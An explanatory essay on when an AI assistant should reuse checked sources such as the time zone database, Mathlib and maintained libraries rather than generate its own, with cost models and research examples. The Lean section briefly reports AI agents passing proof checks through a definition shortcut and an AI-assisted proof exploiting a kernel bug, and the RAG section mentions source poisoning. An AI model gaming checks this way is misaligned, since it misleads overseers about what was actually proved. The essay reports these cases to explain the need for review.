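# When an AI assistant should reuse a checked source instead of writing something new

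## What a vetted artifact is and what checking it establishes

People often ask AI assistants for things that others have already produced with care, such as a proof of a theorem, a function that a group of programmers maintains, or a guideline from a medical society. The assistant can write something new or fetch the existing version, and which is better depends partly on what the earlier checking established.

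Suppose a user asks in December 2026 what time it will be in London when a meeting starts at 9:00 in Vancouver. An assistant that writes out the time zone rules from memory may put Vancouver eight hours behind London in winter and answer 17:00, which is out of date. The B.C. government announced on 2 March, in *Adopting permanent daylight saving time* (2026), that the province's clock change of 8 March would be its last. It told residents in *B.C.'s new time zone (Pacific time)* (2026) that clocks would not go back on 1 November. Vancouver now stays seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which London uses in winter, so the right answer is 16:00. An assistant that calls the time zone database of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) gets 16:00, as long as its copy includes the change made in IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026).

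Writing out the rules is generation, which means the model produces new text, code or proof itself. It draws on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its trained weights without looking anything up. Calling the database is reuse, which means calling, citing or quoting an existing artifact instead of generating a substitute. The database is a vetted artifact, a finished, identifiable piece of work that someone other than the assistant has checked and that the assistant can point to in an answer.

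Models do make mistakes of this sort when they answer from memory. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on clock and calendar arithmetic. On 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5-nano gave exactly the right answer 73.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. Both are small models, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest assistants. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) sorted 200 wrong answers from Llama3-70B by cause. In 48.2% the model had used a wrong UTC offset for at least one place, in 25.3% it had mishandled daylight saving, and in 22.3% it knew both offsets but still got the difference wrong. A correct call to the database and its code avoids all three errors. It does not establish whether the user means the Vancouver in British Columbia or the one in Washington State, which the province's decision did not affect.

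The assistant could also search for the province's announcement and read it before answering. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it writes. The term comes from Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined a model's parametric memory to a searchable store of text outside it. People could inspect what the system had retrieved, and could replace the store when the world changed. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, write the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ as

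$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d \in D} P(y \mid x, d)\, P(d \mid x)$$

where $D$ is the set of retrieved documents, $P(d \mid x)$ is the probability of retrieving document $d$, and $P(y \mid x, d)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ once it has $d$ in front of it. That last factor is still generation. A model can have the announcement in its input and answer 17:00 anyway. How far a model relies on an outside source instead of its own output is its deference, which can be too weak, as here, or too strong, as when it repeats a false document. The false document may even be there on purpose: poisoning is the planting of false or malicious content in a source that a model will retrieve.

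A remembered rule most obviously lacks provenance, the record of where an artifact came from, who checked it and what has changed since. According to IANA's *Contributing to the Time Zone Database*, volunteers propose changes on a public mailing list, usually citing a government announcement, and discuss them there before adoption. The archive is public and the two coordinators, Paul Eggert and Tim Parenti, are named. Someone who doubts the answer of 16:00 can trace it to the release, the discussion and the province's notice.

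"Checked" means something different for a theorem, a software library and a clinical guideline, and each sort of checking leaves its own things open.

### Proofs that a machine checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose development began in 2013. *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) describes how a user imports existing definitions and theorems, writes a new statement in Lean, and builds a proof with tactics, which are programs that write pieces of proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks each step against the rules of logic. It applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

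When the kernel accepts a proof, that establishes the formal statement, relative to the definitions, imported theorems and axioms used. The statement may still not mean what a reader thinks it means. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy example in which a library defines `IsPrime` as "prime and greater than 3" and correctly proves that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes `IsPrime` just means "prime" would wrongly conclude that this also holds for 2 and 3.

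Lean's own conventions can mislead in similar ways. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero returns zero. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the results of running automatic checkers on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a real defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy. The total is not an error rate, because the remaining findings include false alarms and the versions overlap. The collections were also test sets for AI provers and had not been through the review that a shared library requires.

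A model searching for any proof that passes can exploit such gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a run in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition. A person or another agent has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

The kernel is also software, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks for people who don't want to take it on trust. The double check mark in the editor shows that the kernel accepted the current proof, but it appears even when an imported theorem is unfinished. A command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on reveals this. For proofs from untrusted sources, which in the manual include unreviewed AI-generated proofs, a tool called comparator builds the proof in isolation, checks it again, optionally with an independently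 written checker, and confirms that it proves the statement in a trusted file. The user still has to trust the logic, the tool and the isolation, and assume that the checkers don't share a bug. The trusted file must also contain the right statement.

In the summer of 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), the argument exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported it. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) adds that the exploit worked even against comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit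 both the kernel bug and a different bug in nanoda. In September, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reported fixes for three more ways to prove a false theorem, all found with OpenAI's internal models. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they are a reason to be careful with a stranger's proof but a much weaker reason to doubt a theorem in a library whose contributors work in good faith.

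### Mathlib

The main library of this kind is Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. In October 2025, Rothgang counted about 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions in it, many of them automatically generated. It had 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, 26 of whom were maintainers who could accept contributions. Programs called linters flag badly named or fragile code before people look at it, but Rothgang still describes review as a bottleneck.

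Review is worth the wait because the kernel doesn't check whether a result is useful. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) reports that AI agents completed the proof they were given, but that some of the intermediate results remained too tied to implementation details to serve as general theorems. Lean still accepted them. A library needs someone to judge whether others can build on a result as stated.

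Mathlib is one large library because its designers expect any part of mathematics to be useful in combination with any other, so duplicate definitions cause problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a perfect set. The makers of one problem collection encoded it by hand, as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, because Mathlib had no such definition at the time; a later version of the collection uses Mathlib's own `Perfect`. A mathematician working on paper would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean a theorem about one can't be applied to the other until somebody proves them equivalent. An assistant that writes its own definition therefore can't use Mathlib's existing theorems on the subject until it supplies that proof. Finding existing theorems that a new proof can rest on is called premise retrieval, and how often models succeed at it has to be measured.

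### Review and long use

Most software has not been proved correct. People trust a library because other programmers review changes before accepting them, tests run on each new version, and many people use it and report what breaks. A dependency is outside code that a program needs to run. The reuse rate of new code is the share of suitable existing functions that it calls.

Users find faults roughly in proportion to how often they run into them. The 2026b release of the time zone database fixed a buffer overflow (writing past the end of reserved memory) in the program that compiles its rules. Hostile input could trigger the overflow, but ordinary users were unlikely to encounter it. Similarly, the September release of Lean by default won't build with versions older than 6.3.0 of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in those versions could lead Lean to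 unsound results in corner cases. So years of use are good evidence that a function handles ordinary input, but much weaker evidence that it handles input few people have tried.

The evidence can be uneven within a single artifact too. IANA's *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data* warns that the database "is not authoritative, and it surely has errors". The database's scope is civil time since 1970. Most entries for earlier dates come from unreliable sources, often astrology books whose compilers evidently invented times they did not know. A program queries the database the same way for a meeting next week and a birth in 1910, but the 1910 answer has been checked far less.

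A review also applies to a specific version. Pinning a dependency, or fixing it to one exact version, ensures that a program runs the code somebody examined, but the program then misses later corrections until someone changes the pin.

### Issue by an authority

Standards, statutes and clinical guidelines get their authority from the body that issues them. Sometimes that body's decision is enough to make the content true. Legal time in Vancouver, for example, is seven hours behind UTC because the province decided so, and no evidence could show that the province was mistaken. A clinical guideline, however, establishes only that a particular body recommends a treatment, normally after experts have weighed the evidence. The experts may have weighed it badly, or better trials may have appeared since.

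Neither kind of document is guaranteed to fit the case at hand. A recommendation for adults is not advice for a child, even if a respected society published it. Practice can also differ from the text. IANA notes that places sometimes deliberately flout the legal time, and that from 1891 to 1911 French law itself required clocks inside railway stations to run five minutes behind those outside. An assistant that cites the right authority still has to establish that the document applies and is in force.

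Different kinds of checking often support one another. Volunteers maintain the time zone database, which records rules made by governments. The 2024 edition of POSIX, an international standard for Unix-like operating systems, requires systems to support the database.

### Degrees of reuse

An assistant stays closest to a vetted artifact when it calls the artifact unchanged, as a program does when it looks up Vancouver's offset in the time zone database at the moment it needs it. An exact copy is a small step further away, because once a new release comes out, the copy is out of date until someone updates it. The database system PostgreSQL keeps its own copy of the time zone data, and *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026c* (Lane, 2026) updated that copy after Alberta and Morocco changed their rules in 2026.

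Quoting keeps the words or the number but drops their context. IANA describes a case where someone schedules a meeting for 13:00 Dublin time next October, and Ireland then changes its daylight saving rules before the meeting. Software that relies on its earlier conversion will get the time wrong, although the database was correct when consulted. Quoting a theorem can likewise leave out the definition of `IsPrime`, and quoting a recommendation can leave out which patients it covers. Attribution, which links a statement to a source that supports it, at least lets the reader find what is missing.

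After someone adapts a vetted artifact, the original check covers only the parts left unchanged. In the time zone database, for example, release 2026b models British Columbia's time zone change as happening on 1 November, although it took legal effect on 9 March 2026. This works around a limitation in two widely used software packages. The UTC offset is the same either way, so conversions are correct, but the workaround affects the answer a program gets when it checks whether Vancouver was on daylight saving time in July. The maintainers labelled the workaround a temporary hack and said when they would remove it. An assistant that edits a borrowed function needs to leave a similar note so that others can tell which parts were vetted.

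How much assurance an artifact loses when it is adapted depends on whether anyone can repeat the check. Lean can recheck an edited proof immediately. A library's tests will run on edited code, but its years of use are evidence only about the old version. If an assistant changes a dose in a clinical guideline, it can't run any test that would restore the issuing body's approval.

Paraphrase loses the most, because someone must compare the two meanings before any of the checking carries over. OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, exists both as a written paper and as a Lean proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a solution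 using $m+4$ derivatives of the input:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

Here $F$ is the input, $N^{-1}F$ the solution, and $C_m$ a constant that does not depend on $F$. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$ derivatives, so it is weaker and does not confirm the lemma as written. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof cannot establish that the paper is correct, not that the paper is wrong.

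They also gave a chatbot a deliberately faulty argument that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The argument factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, when the correct factors are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. The claim was true and the kernel could correctly accept the code, but a user who took that as confirmation of the original argument would still have believed the wrong factorisation.

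## How to weigh reuse against generation

Checking makes a source more reliable, but an assistant still has to find the source and adapt it to the task. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks for a program that reads the bank's statement files. The assistant can write the program itself or look for a maintained library that reads the same format. Each option has several drawbacks for the treasurer, and measuring them all in one unit, such as dollars, makes the totals comparable.

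Generation costs the writing, the checking and the upkeep, plus the harm $H$ that a failure would do multiplied by its probability $p_G$. Reuse saves the writing, but someone has to fit the library to the task and keep it up to date, and it has its own probability of failure, $p_R$:

$$G = \text{writing} + \text{checking} + \text{upkeep} + p_G H$$

$$R = \text{fitting} + \text{upkeep} + p_R H$$

In *Our Software Dependency Problem*, Cox (2019) assesses a bad dependency in much the same way, multiplying the harm of each bad outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Cox, who worked on dependencies for the Go programming language, notes that the harm depends on the setting. In a hobby project, most failures only waste some time, so their probability hardly matters. In software that a company must maintain for years, a failure can expose customers' data or put the company out of business.

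Suppose writing the treasurer's program costs 2 dollars, checking it costs 3, and upkeep costs 1. A 2% chance of a failure that would cost 200 dollars adds 4, so $G = 10$. Fitting a library instead costs 1, upkeep costs 1, and a 0.5% chance of the same failure adds 1, so $R = 3$.

### When a search is worth its cost

With the library already in hand, the assistant should obviously use it. Usually, though, the assistant doesn't know whether there is one. Let $S$ be the cost of a search and $h$ the chance that a suitable library exists, and assume for now that the search finds it if it does. An assistant that searches first pays $S$ in any case, then $R$ if it finds a library and $G$ if it doesn't. This is cheaper than writing straight away when

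$$S + hR + (1-h)G < G, \quad\text{or}\quad h\,(G - R) > S$$

If a search costs 1 dollar, the treasurer's assistant should search whenever $h$ is above $1/(10-3) = 1/7$, or about 14%. A search can be worthwhile even when it will probably find nothing, because a success saves 7 dollars.

| Situation | $G$ | $R$ | Search if $h$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's accounts | 10 | 3 | 1/7 (14%) |
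| A failure does ten times the harm | 46 | 12 | 1/34 (3%) |
| A failure does no harm | 6 | 2 | 1/4 (25%) |
| The library fits poorly | 10 | 9 | 1 (never) |

In the last row, fitting the library costs 4 dollars instead of 1, and the changes make it as likely to fail as new code. Reuse then saves only 1 dollar, and the search cancels that saving.

Higher stakes usually favour searching, but not always. Each extra dollar of harm changes $G - R$ by $p_G - p_R$, so higher stakes favour whichever option is less likely to fail. If the poorly fitting library had a 3% chance of failure and a failure cost 2,000 dollars, the expected cost would be 65 dollars for reuse and 46 dollars for new code. The assistant should then write its own program even if it could get the library for free.

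The assistant may also pick a library that looks suitable and isn't. Let $f$ be the chance of this and $B$ the total cost when it happens. The condition becomes

$$h\,(G - R) > S + f\,(B - G)$$

With $f = 5\%$ and $B = 30$, the right-hand side is 2 and the threshold doubles to 2/7. An assistant that is poor at recognising bad matches should therefore search less often or inspect what it finds more carefully.

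A search can also miss a library that exists. If each search has a 70% chance of finding an existing library, searching is worthwhile when $0.7h(G-R) > S$. If $h$ starts at 50%, the left-hand side is 2.45, so the assistant searches. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers $h$ to 23% and the left-hand side to 1.13, so a second search is still barely worthwhile. After another failure, $h$ is 8%, the left-hand side is 0.4, and the assistant should start writing. This assumes that the two searches' misses are independent. Repeating the same query in the same index would help much less.

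### What a track record proves

The library's low chance of failure has to come from somewhere, and for most libraries the evidence is years of use. Suppose people have used a library $n$ times without a failure, and each use fails independently with the same probability $p$. The chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

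After 300 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. If one of the $n$ uses failed, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. The true rate may be far lower than these bounds.

The bound also applies to the failure rate per use. If the treasurer's program will read 1,000 statements, keeping the chance of any failure to 0.5% requires a failure rate of 0.0005% per statement, and demonstrating that takes about 600,000 failure-free uses. A popular library could have such a record. For a new program, reading 20 test files correctly would not rule out a 14% failure rate.

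The calculation is only meaningful if the past uses resemble the new one. A track record, like a review, applies only to the version that was used. If everyone so far has used a library to read statements from British banks, their experience is weak evidence about how it will handle a Japanese one. Reading the same file a thousand times counts as a single use. Someone also has to notice the failures, since a library that silently drops one transaction in a million could keep a perfect record for years. Download counts don't show whether the past uses were similar to the new one, whether they differed from each other, or whether anyone would have noticed an error.

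Even a record that meets all the conditions supports only modest claims. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) covers requirements such as a rate of one failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate, and then sees $t$ hours without a failure, should give only even odds to another $t$ hours without one. They concluded that testing software or watching it run cannot establish such extreme reliability, and that the other evidence then available was not enough to make up the shortfall.

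*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) shows how many bugs can remain in a program with a long record of use. CPython runs almost all Python code. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy its functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. With 16% of CPython done, the work had produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the program or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang say that bugs remain in unusual cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. Few users ever trigger such cases, but attackers look for them, and the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the input.

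### Evidence from human programmers

Software engineers studied reuse long before AI assistants could write code. In *An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability*, Mohagheghi, Conradi and colleagues (2004) examined Ericsson's defect and change records for a large telecoms system. Components reused across products had fewer defects for their size than those used in only one, and they changed less between releases. A larger share of the reused components' defects were of the highest severity, but fewer were found after delivery, which Mohagheghi and colleagues took as a sign that developers gave them priority.

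This evidence supports a lower $p_R$, but it comes from a single company, and nobody randomly chose which components to reuse. Engineers may well share the parts that are already stable and keep the awkward, fast-changing ones in a single product. Ericsson's developers were also reusing their own company's code, so an assistant that installs a stranger's package can't count on its defects getting the same attention.

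The cost of fitting has a better-developed theory. COCOMO II, a model for estimating the cost of software projects that Boehm and colleagues (2000) describe in *Software Cost Estimation with COCOMO II*, converts adapted code into the amount of new code that would take the same effort. It starts with a weighted average:

$$AAF = 0.4\,DM + 0.3\,CM + 0.3\,IM$$

$DM$ is the percentage of the design that programmers change and $CM$ the percentage of the code. $IM$ is the effort of integrating and testing the result, as a percentage of what new software of that size would need. Each adapted line then counts as $AAM$ new lines, where

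$$AAM = \begin{cases} \dfrac{AA + AAF\,(1 + 0.02 \cdot SU \cdot UNFM)}{100} & \text{if } AAF \le 50 \\[2ex] \dfrac{AA + AAF + SU \cdot UNFM}{100} & \text{if } AAF > 50 \end{cases}$$

$AA$ represents the work of deciding whether the component is suitable and runs from 0 to 8. $SU$ runs from 10 for very clear code to 50 for tangled code, and $UNFM$ runs from 0 for a programmer who knows the code to 1 for one who has never seen it. The $SU$ term is omitted when programmers don't modify the code.

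Reusing a 1,000-line component with $AA = 4$ takes as much effort as writing 70 new lines if programmers leave it unchanged and integration takes 10% of the usual effort. This rises to 320 lines if they change 10% of the design and 15% of the code, integration takes 30% of the usual effort, and the code is of average clarity but new to them. If they change half the design and 60% of the code, have to retest everything, and find the code a mess, reuse takes as much effort as writing 1,220 new lines, which is more than starting again would take.

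The effort of reusing code rises steeply with the first few changes because a programmer has to understand the code before editing it, then check how it connects to everything else. Boehm and colleagues based this pattern partly on Richard Selby's analysis of nearly 3,000 reused modules at a NASA software laboratory. The exact ratios are unlikely to apply to an assistant, because they describe people, and an assistant both reads unfamiliar code and writes new code much faster than people do. The basic difference between calling a library and editing one probably still applies, since an edit also makes the earlier checking less reliable.

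Fitting a package into a program takes work even without edits. Cox's list of what to inspect before adopting a package includes the documentation, code quality, tests, open bug reports, signs of recent maintenance, past security problems and the licence. The same inspection should cover every package it depends on, and Cox notes that many developers have never looked at that list. Upkeep continues for as long as the program runs. Cox argues against putting off upgrades, because ten small changes are less work than one equivalent large one.

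Google's book on software engineering, available on its Abseil project's website, goes further and advises readers to prefer source control problems to dependency management problems, all else being equal. In other words, code that an organisation controls is easier to maintain than code that strangers may change. This also applies to new code written by an assistant, if someone in the organisation understands it well enough to maintain it. The risk of attacks through packages is another reason to have fewer dependencies.

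### Deciding one request at a time

The assistant can't decide what to do about the treasurer's bank from an average over many components, because it may be very good at one file format and poor at another. Research on classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category, offers a way to handle this variation.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. If an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and declining costs $d$, the classifier should decline an input $x$ whenever

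$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) > d$$

The left-hand side is the chance that the classifier's best answer is wrong. If sending a case to a person costs $5 and an error costs $100, the classifier should decline to answer whenever that chance is above 5%.

The search rule has the same form. Let $g$ be the cost of writing, checking and upkeep, so that $G = g + p_G H$. Solving $h(G-R) > S$ for the assistant's own chance of failure gives

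$$p_G > \frac{S/h + R - g}{H}$$

For the treasurer, $g = 6$ and $H = 200$. If there is a 10% chance that a library exists, the assistant should search when its own program would have more than a 3.5% chance of failing. The rule depends on the assistant estimating its chance of failure realistically, because an assistant that underestimates it will not search when it should. Developers can train models to decide when to look things up.

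Chow's cost of declining is the same for every input, as if the person who takes over were equally good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, dropped this assumption. Their system either answers or passes the input to an expert, who may also be wrong. If all errors cost the same and consulting the expert is free, the system should defer when

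$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \ge \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

In one experiment, a classifier could label a photograph itself or pass it to a simulated expert, who knew some of the ten categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. When the classifier is unsure, passing the photograph on doesn't help if the expert would only guess. Similarly, an assistant that is unsure about an obscure file format shouldn't turn to a library that handles the format badly.

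To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag gave the classifier one extra category, "defer", and trained it to minimise

$$-\log q_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $m$ is the expert's answer and $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to each option. The first term rewards it for knowing the answer. The second applies only when the expert was right, and rewards it for deferring. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough classifier, minimising this quantity leads to the best rule for deferring. A vetted artifact can take the expert's place, with one difference. Their expert always gives an answer, whereas the assistant may search and find nothing, which is why the search rule also needs $h$.

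### When a machine can check new code

Most of the case for reuse rests on new code being more likely to fail. That could change if formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, became much less expensive. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make this happen. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would choose such code over handwritten code. If that prediction is right, an assistant seems to have little reason to prefer a library merely because it is old.

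The treasurer's figures show how strong this argument is. If a proof costs no more than the ordinary checking and cuts the new program's chance of failure from 2% to 0.1%, $G$ falls from 10 to 6.2 and the threshold for searching rises from 14% to 31%. If a failure would cost 2,000 dollars, $G$ with the proof is 8 and $R$ is 12, so the assistant should write new code even if it has already found the library.

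But the assistant could also prove the library correct. If the proof costs 3 dollars and also lowers the library's chance of failure to 0.1%, reuse costs 7 dollars and is again cheaper than writing new code. Cheap proofs make a library's age less important, but they don't necessarily favour new code. Much of the large-scale proof work in 2026 has been on software that people already use.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that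 each of 239 such tests exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked the proofs. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

The proofs for the 123 libraries are much stronger evidence than a record of failure-free fuzz tests, which can try only some of the inputs. But they cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover functions that the tests never call, or the different machine code that the same library compiles to on an ordinary laptop. They establish that the output is right only where an assertion checks it, so a library with such a proof could still read the treasurer's payments as receipts without crashing.

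The project also found bugs in long-established libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof covers only the repaired version and doesn't help people who keep the old one.

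People still have to check the statement of what was proved, as they do for a theorem, and for software that statement can be long. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol, without modifying its code. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines stating what the software should do and how the processor behaves. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, but the size of the Signal specification supports their argument.

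Verified Garbage (2026) comes closer to what Kleppmann had in mind. It is a cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly, the low-level language of processor instructions, for six families of processor. Lean proofs establish that each routine matches its specification and that its running time doesn't reveal secret data. Language models also wrote the specifications, which people then reviewed. The developers have long maintained widely used cryptographic libraries, and they have complete confidence in the assembly code, given the specifications. But they call the library an experiment that "will benefit from time and feedback". The proofs assume that the specifications are correct and that processors behave as modeled. Using the library can reveal errors in either assumption.

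The specification can itself be a checked source. Anthropic had Claude write a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995, and matched the statement to the one already in Mathlib. The proof is new, but a reader who trusts Mathlib's statement doesn't have to check that Claude proved the right theorem. For a program that reads bank statements, the bank's published description of the format could serve as the specification, though someone would first have to translate it into a formal language.

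### When to write something new

Very small functions are often not worth a dependency, because they take little effort to write. Cox describes `escape-string-regexp`, an eight-line package on NPM, the JavaScript package manager. In January 2019, almost a thousand other packages depended on it directly, and 30% of NPM's 750,000 packages did so at least indirectly. In March 2016, the developer of `left-pad`, a single eight-line function, deleted it from NPM and broke the builds of most people who used Node.js, a system for running JavaScript.

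Cox explains that before package managers, installing a library took so much effort that only large ones were worth reusing. Package managers removed almost all of that effort, and tiny packages followed. AI assistants have now made writing code easy too, which should raise the size at which a dependency is worth adding. When a program needs only a small part of a library, Cox suggests copying that part, and quotes a Go proverb: "A little copying is better than a little dependency." The programmer then has to fix any bugs in the copy. An assistant should also check that the function is trivial. Converting Vancouver time to London time, for example, looks like a single addition, but the number to add can change when a government changes the rules.

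Even an excellent library may not suit a particular project. When Cox and Jeff Dean began work on Google Code Search in 2006, the obvious choice for matching text patterns was PCRE, a popular library. Google's security team told them that PCRE had a history of buffer overflows, which mattered because strangers would be typing in the patterns. In one basic test it also ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. They first planned to isolate the risky part of PCRE, then to replace that part, and then to use a different library for the rest. Eventually they wrote their own library and released it as RE2. Changing course was fairly easy because they had put a thin layer of their own code between PCRE and the rest of the program, and only that layer had to change.

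Writing something new is also a good choice when the assistant can check the result completely and with little effort. Suppose a manager asks for a staff rota in which nobody works two consecutive night shifts. A short program can confirm that a new rota follows every rule, so the manager doesn't need one that experts have already approved. The rules themselves still have to be right, but reusing an old rota wouldn't help with that.

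Finally, the problem may be new, so that $h$ is close to zero and a search is likely to be wasted. Often only part of a task is new. If the charity has its own formula for dividing donations among its projects, no library will contain it, so the assistant should write that part and ask the treasurer to check it against a few past months. It can still use a library to read the statements.

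## Finding and using theorems that are already proved

An assistant that writes proofs in Lean normally has the whole Mathlib library on disk, but it still has to find the few theorems, out of hundreds of thousands, that its proof can use. Its memory of them is unreliable. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to prove 4,028 lemmas, which are small theorems meant for use in other proofs, without looking anything up. The best model, GPT-5.1 on a low reasoning setting, proved 19%, and its main weakness was calling lemmas that do not exist.

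Often the assistant doesn't even know what to look for. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSearch v2*, give the example of proving that for every prime $p$ the polynomial

$$\frac{x^p-1}{x-1}$$

is irreducible, meaning that it is not the product of two lower-degree polynomials with integer coefficients. The textbook proof replaces $x$ with $y+1$. For $p=5$ this gives

$$\frac{(y+1)^5-1}{y} = y^4+5y^3+10y^2+10y+5$$

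Every coefficient after the first is divisible by 5, and the last is not divisible by 25, so the polynomial is irreducible by a theorem called Eisenstein's criterion. To prove this in Lean for every $p$, an assistant has to show that the coefficients always follow this pattern and that the substitution doesn't affect irreducibility.

Three lemmas in Mathlib make that work unnecessary. `geom_sum_mul` states that

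$$\left(\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} x^i\right)(x-1) = x^n-1$$

so the fraction equals $1 + x + \dots + x^{p-1}$. `Polynomial.cyclotomic_prime` identifies this sum as $\Phi_p$, the $p$-th cyclotomic polynomial, one of a family that mathematicians have studied for centuries. `Polynomial.cyclotomic.irreducible` states that every $\Phi_n$ with $n>0$ is irreducible over the integers, which finishes the proof. The lemmas are in three distant parts of Mathlib, and the problem never mentions the word "cyclotomic", so a search for its wording would probably miss the last two. Without any one of the three, the proof has a gap.

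### How LeanSearch v2 searches

LeanSearch v2 has two modes. Its standard mode searches for single declarations, which are named items such as theorems and definitions. To build the index, a program extracts each declaration from Mathlib and records which others it refers to. A language model then describes each one in plain language, starting with those that depend on no others and working upwards. When it reaches a theorem about cyclotomic polynomials, for example, it already has a description of what they are.

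An embedding model converts each description, together with the formal statement, into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same for the user's query. The engine ranks declarations by cosine similarity, which for a query vector $q$ and a declaration vector $d$ is

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

This is fast but crude, because the model processes the query and the declaration separately. A second model, the reranker, processes the query together with each of the top 50 candidates, and the engine re-sorts them by the reranker's probability that each is relevant. Gao and colleagues trained neither model on Mathlib, which makes the system easier to maintain as the library changes.

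They tested this mode on 810 queries with one right answer each. A system scored $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if the right declaration was at rank $r$ in the first ten results, and zero otherwise, so first place earned 1 and third place 0.5. LeanSearch v2 averaged 0.62 and the next-best engine, Lean Finder, averaged 0.53. Without the reranker, LeanSearch v2 averaged 0.49.

The reasoning mode looks for all the lemmas that a proof needs, using the standard mode as a tool:

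1. **Sketch.** A model reads the theorem and outlines a proof. For each step it writes a query describing a result that ought to exist, without naming any Mathlib lemma.
2. **Retrieve.** The standard mode runs each query.
3. **Filter.** Another model discards the candidates that don't help with the step, even if that leaves none.
4. **Judge.** A model decides whether the library can support the whole sketch. If not, it lists the steps that failed and the reasons.
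5. **Revise.** A model rewrites the sketch using that feedback, and the search starts again, up to three times.

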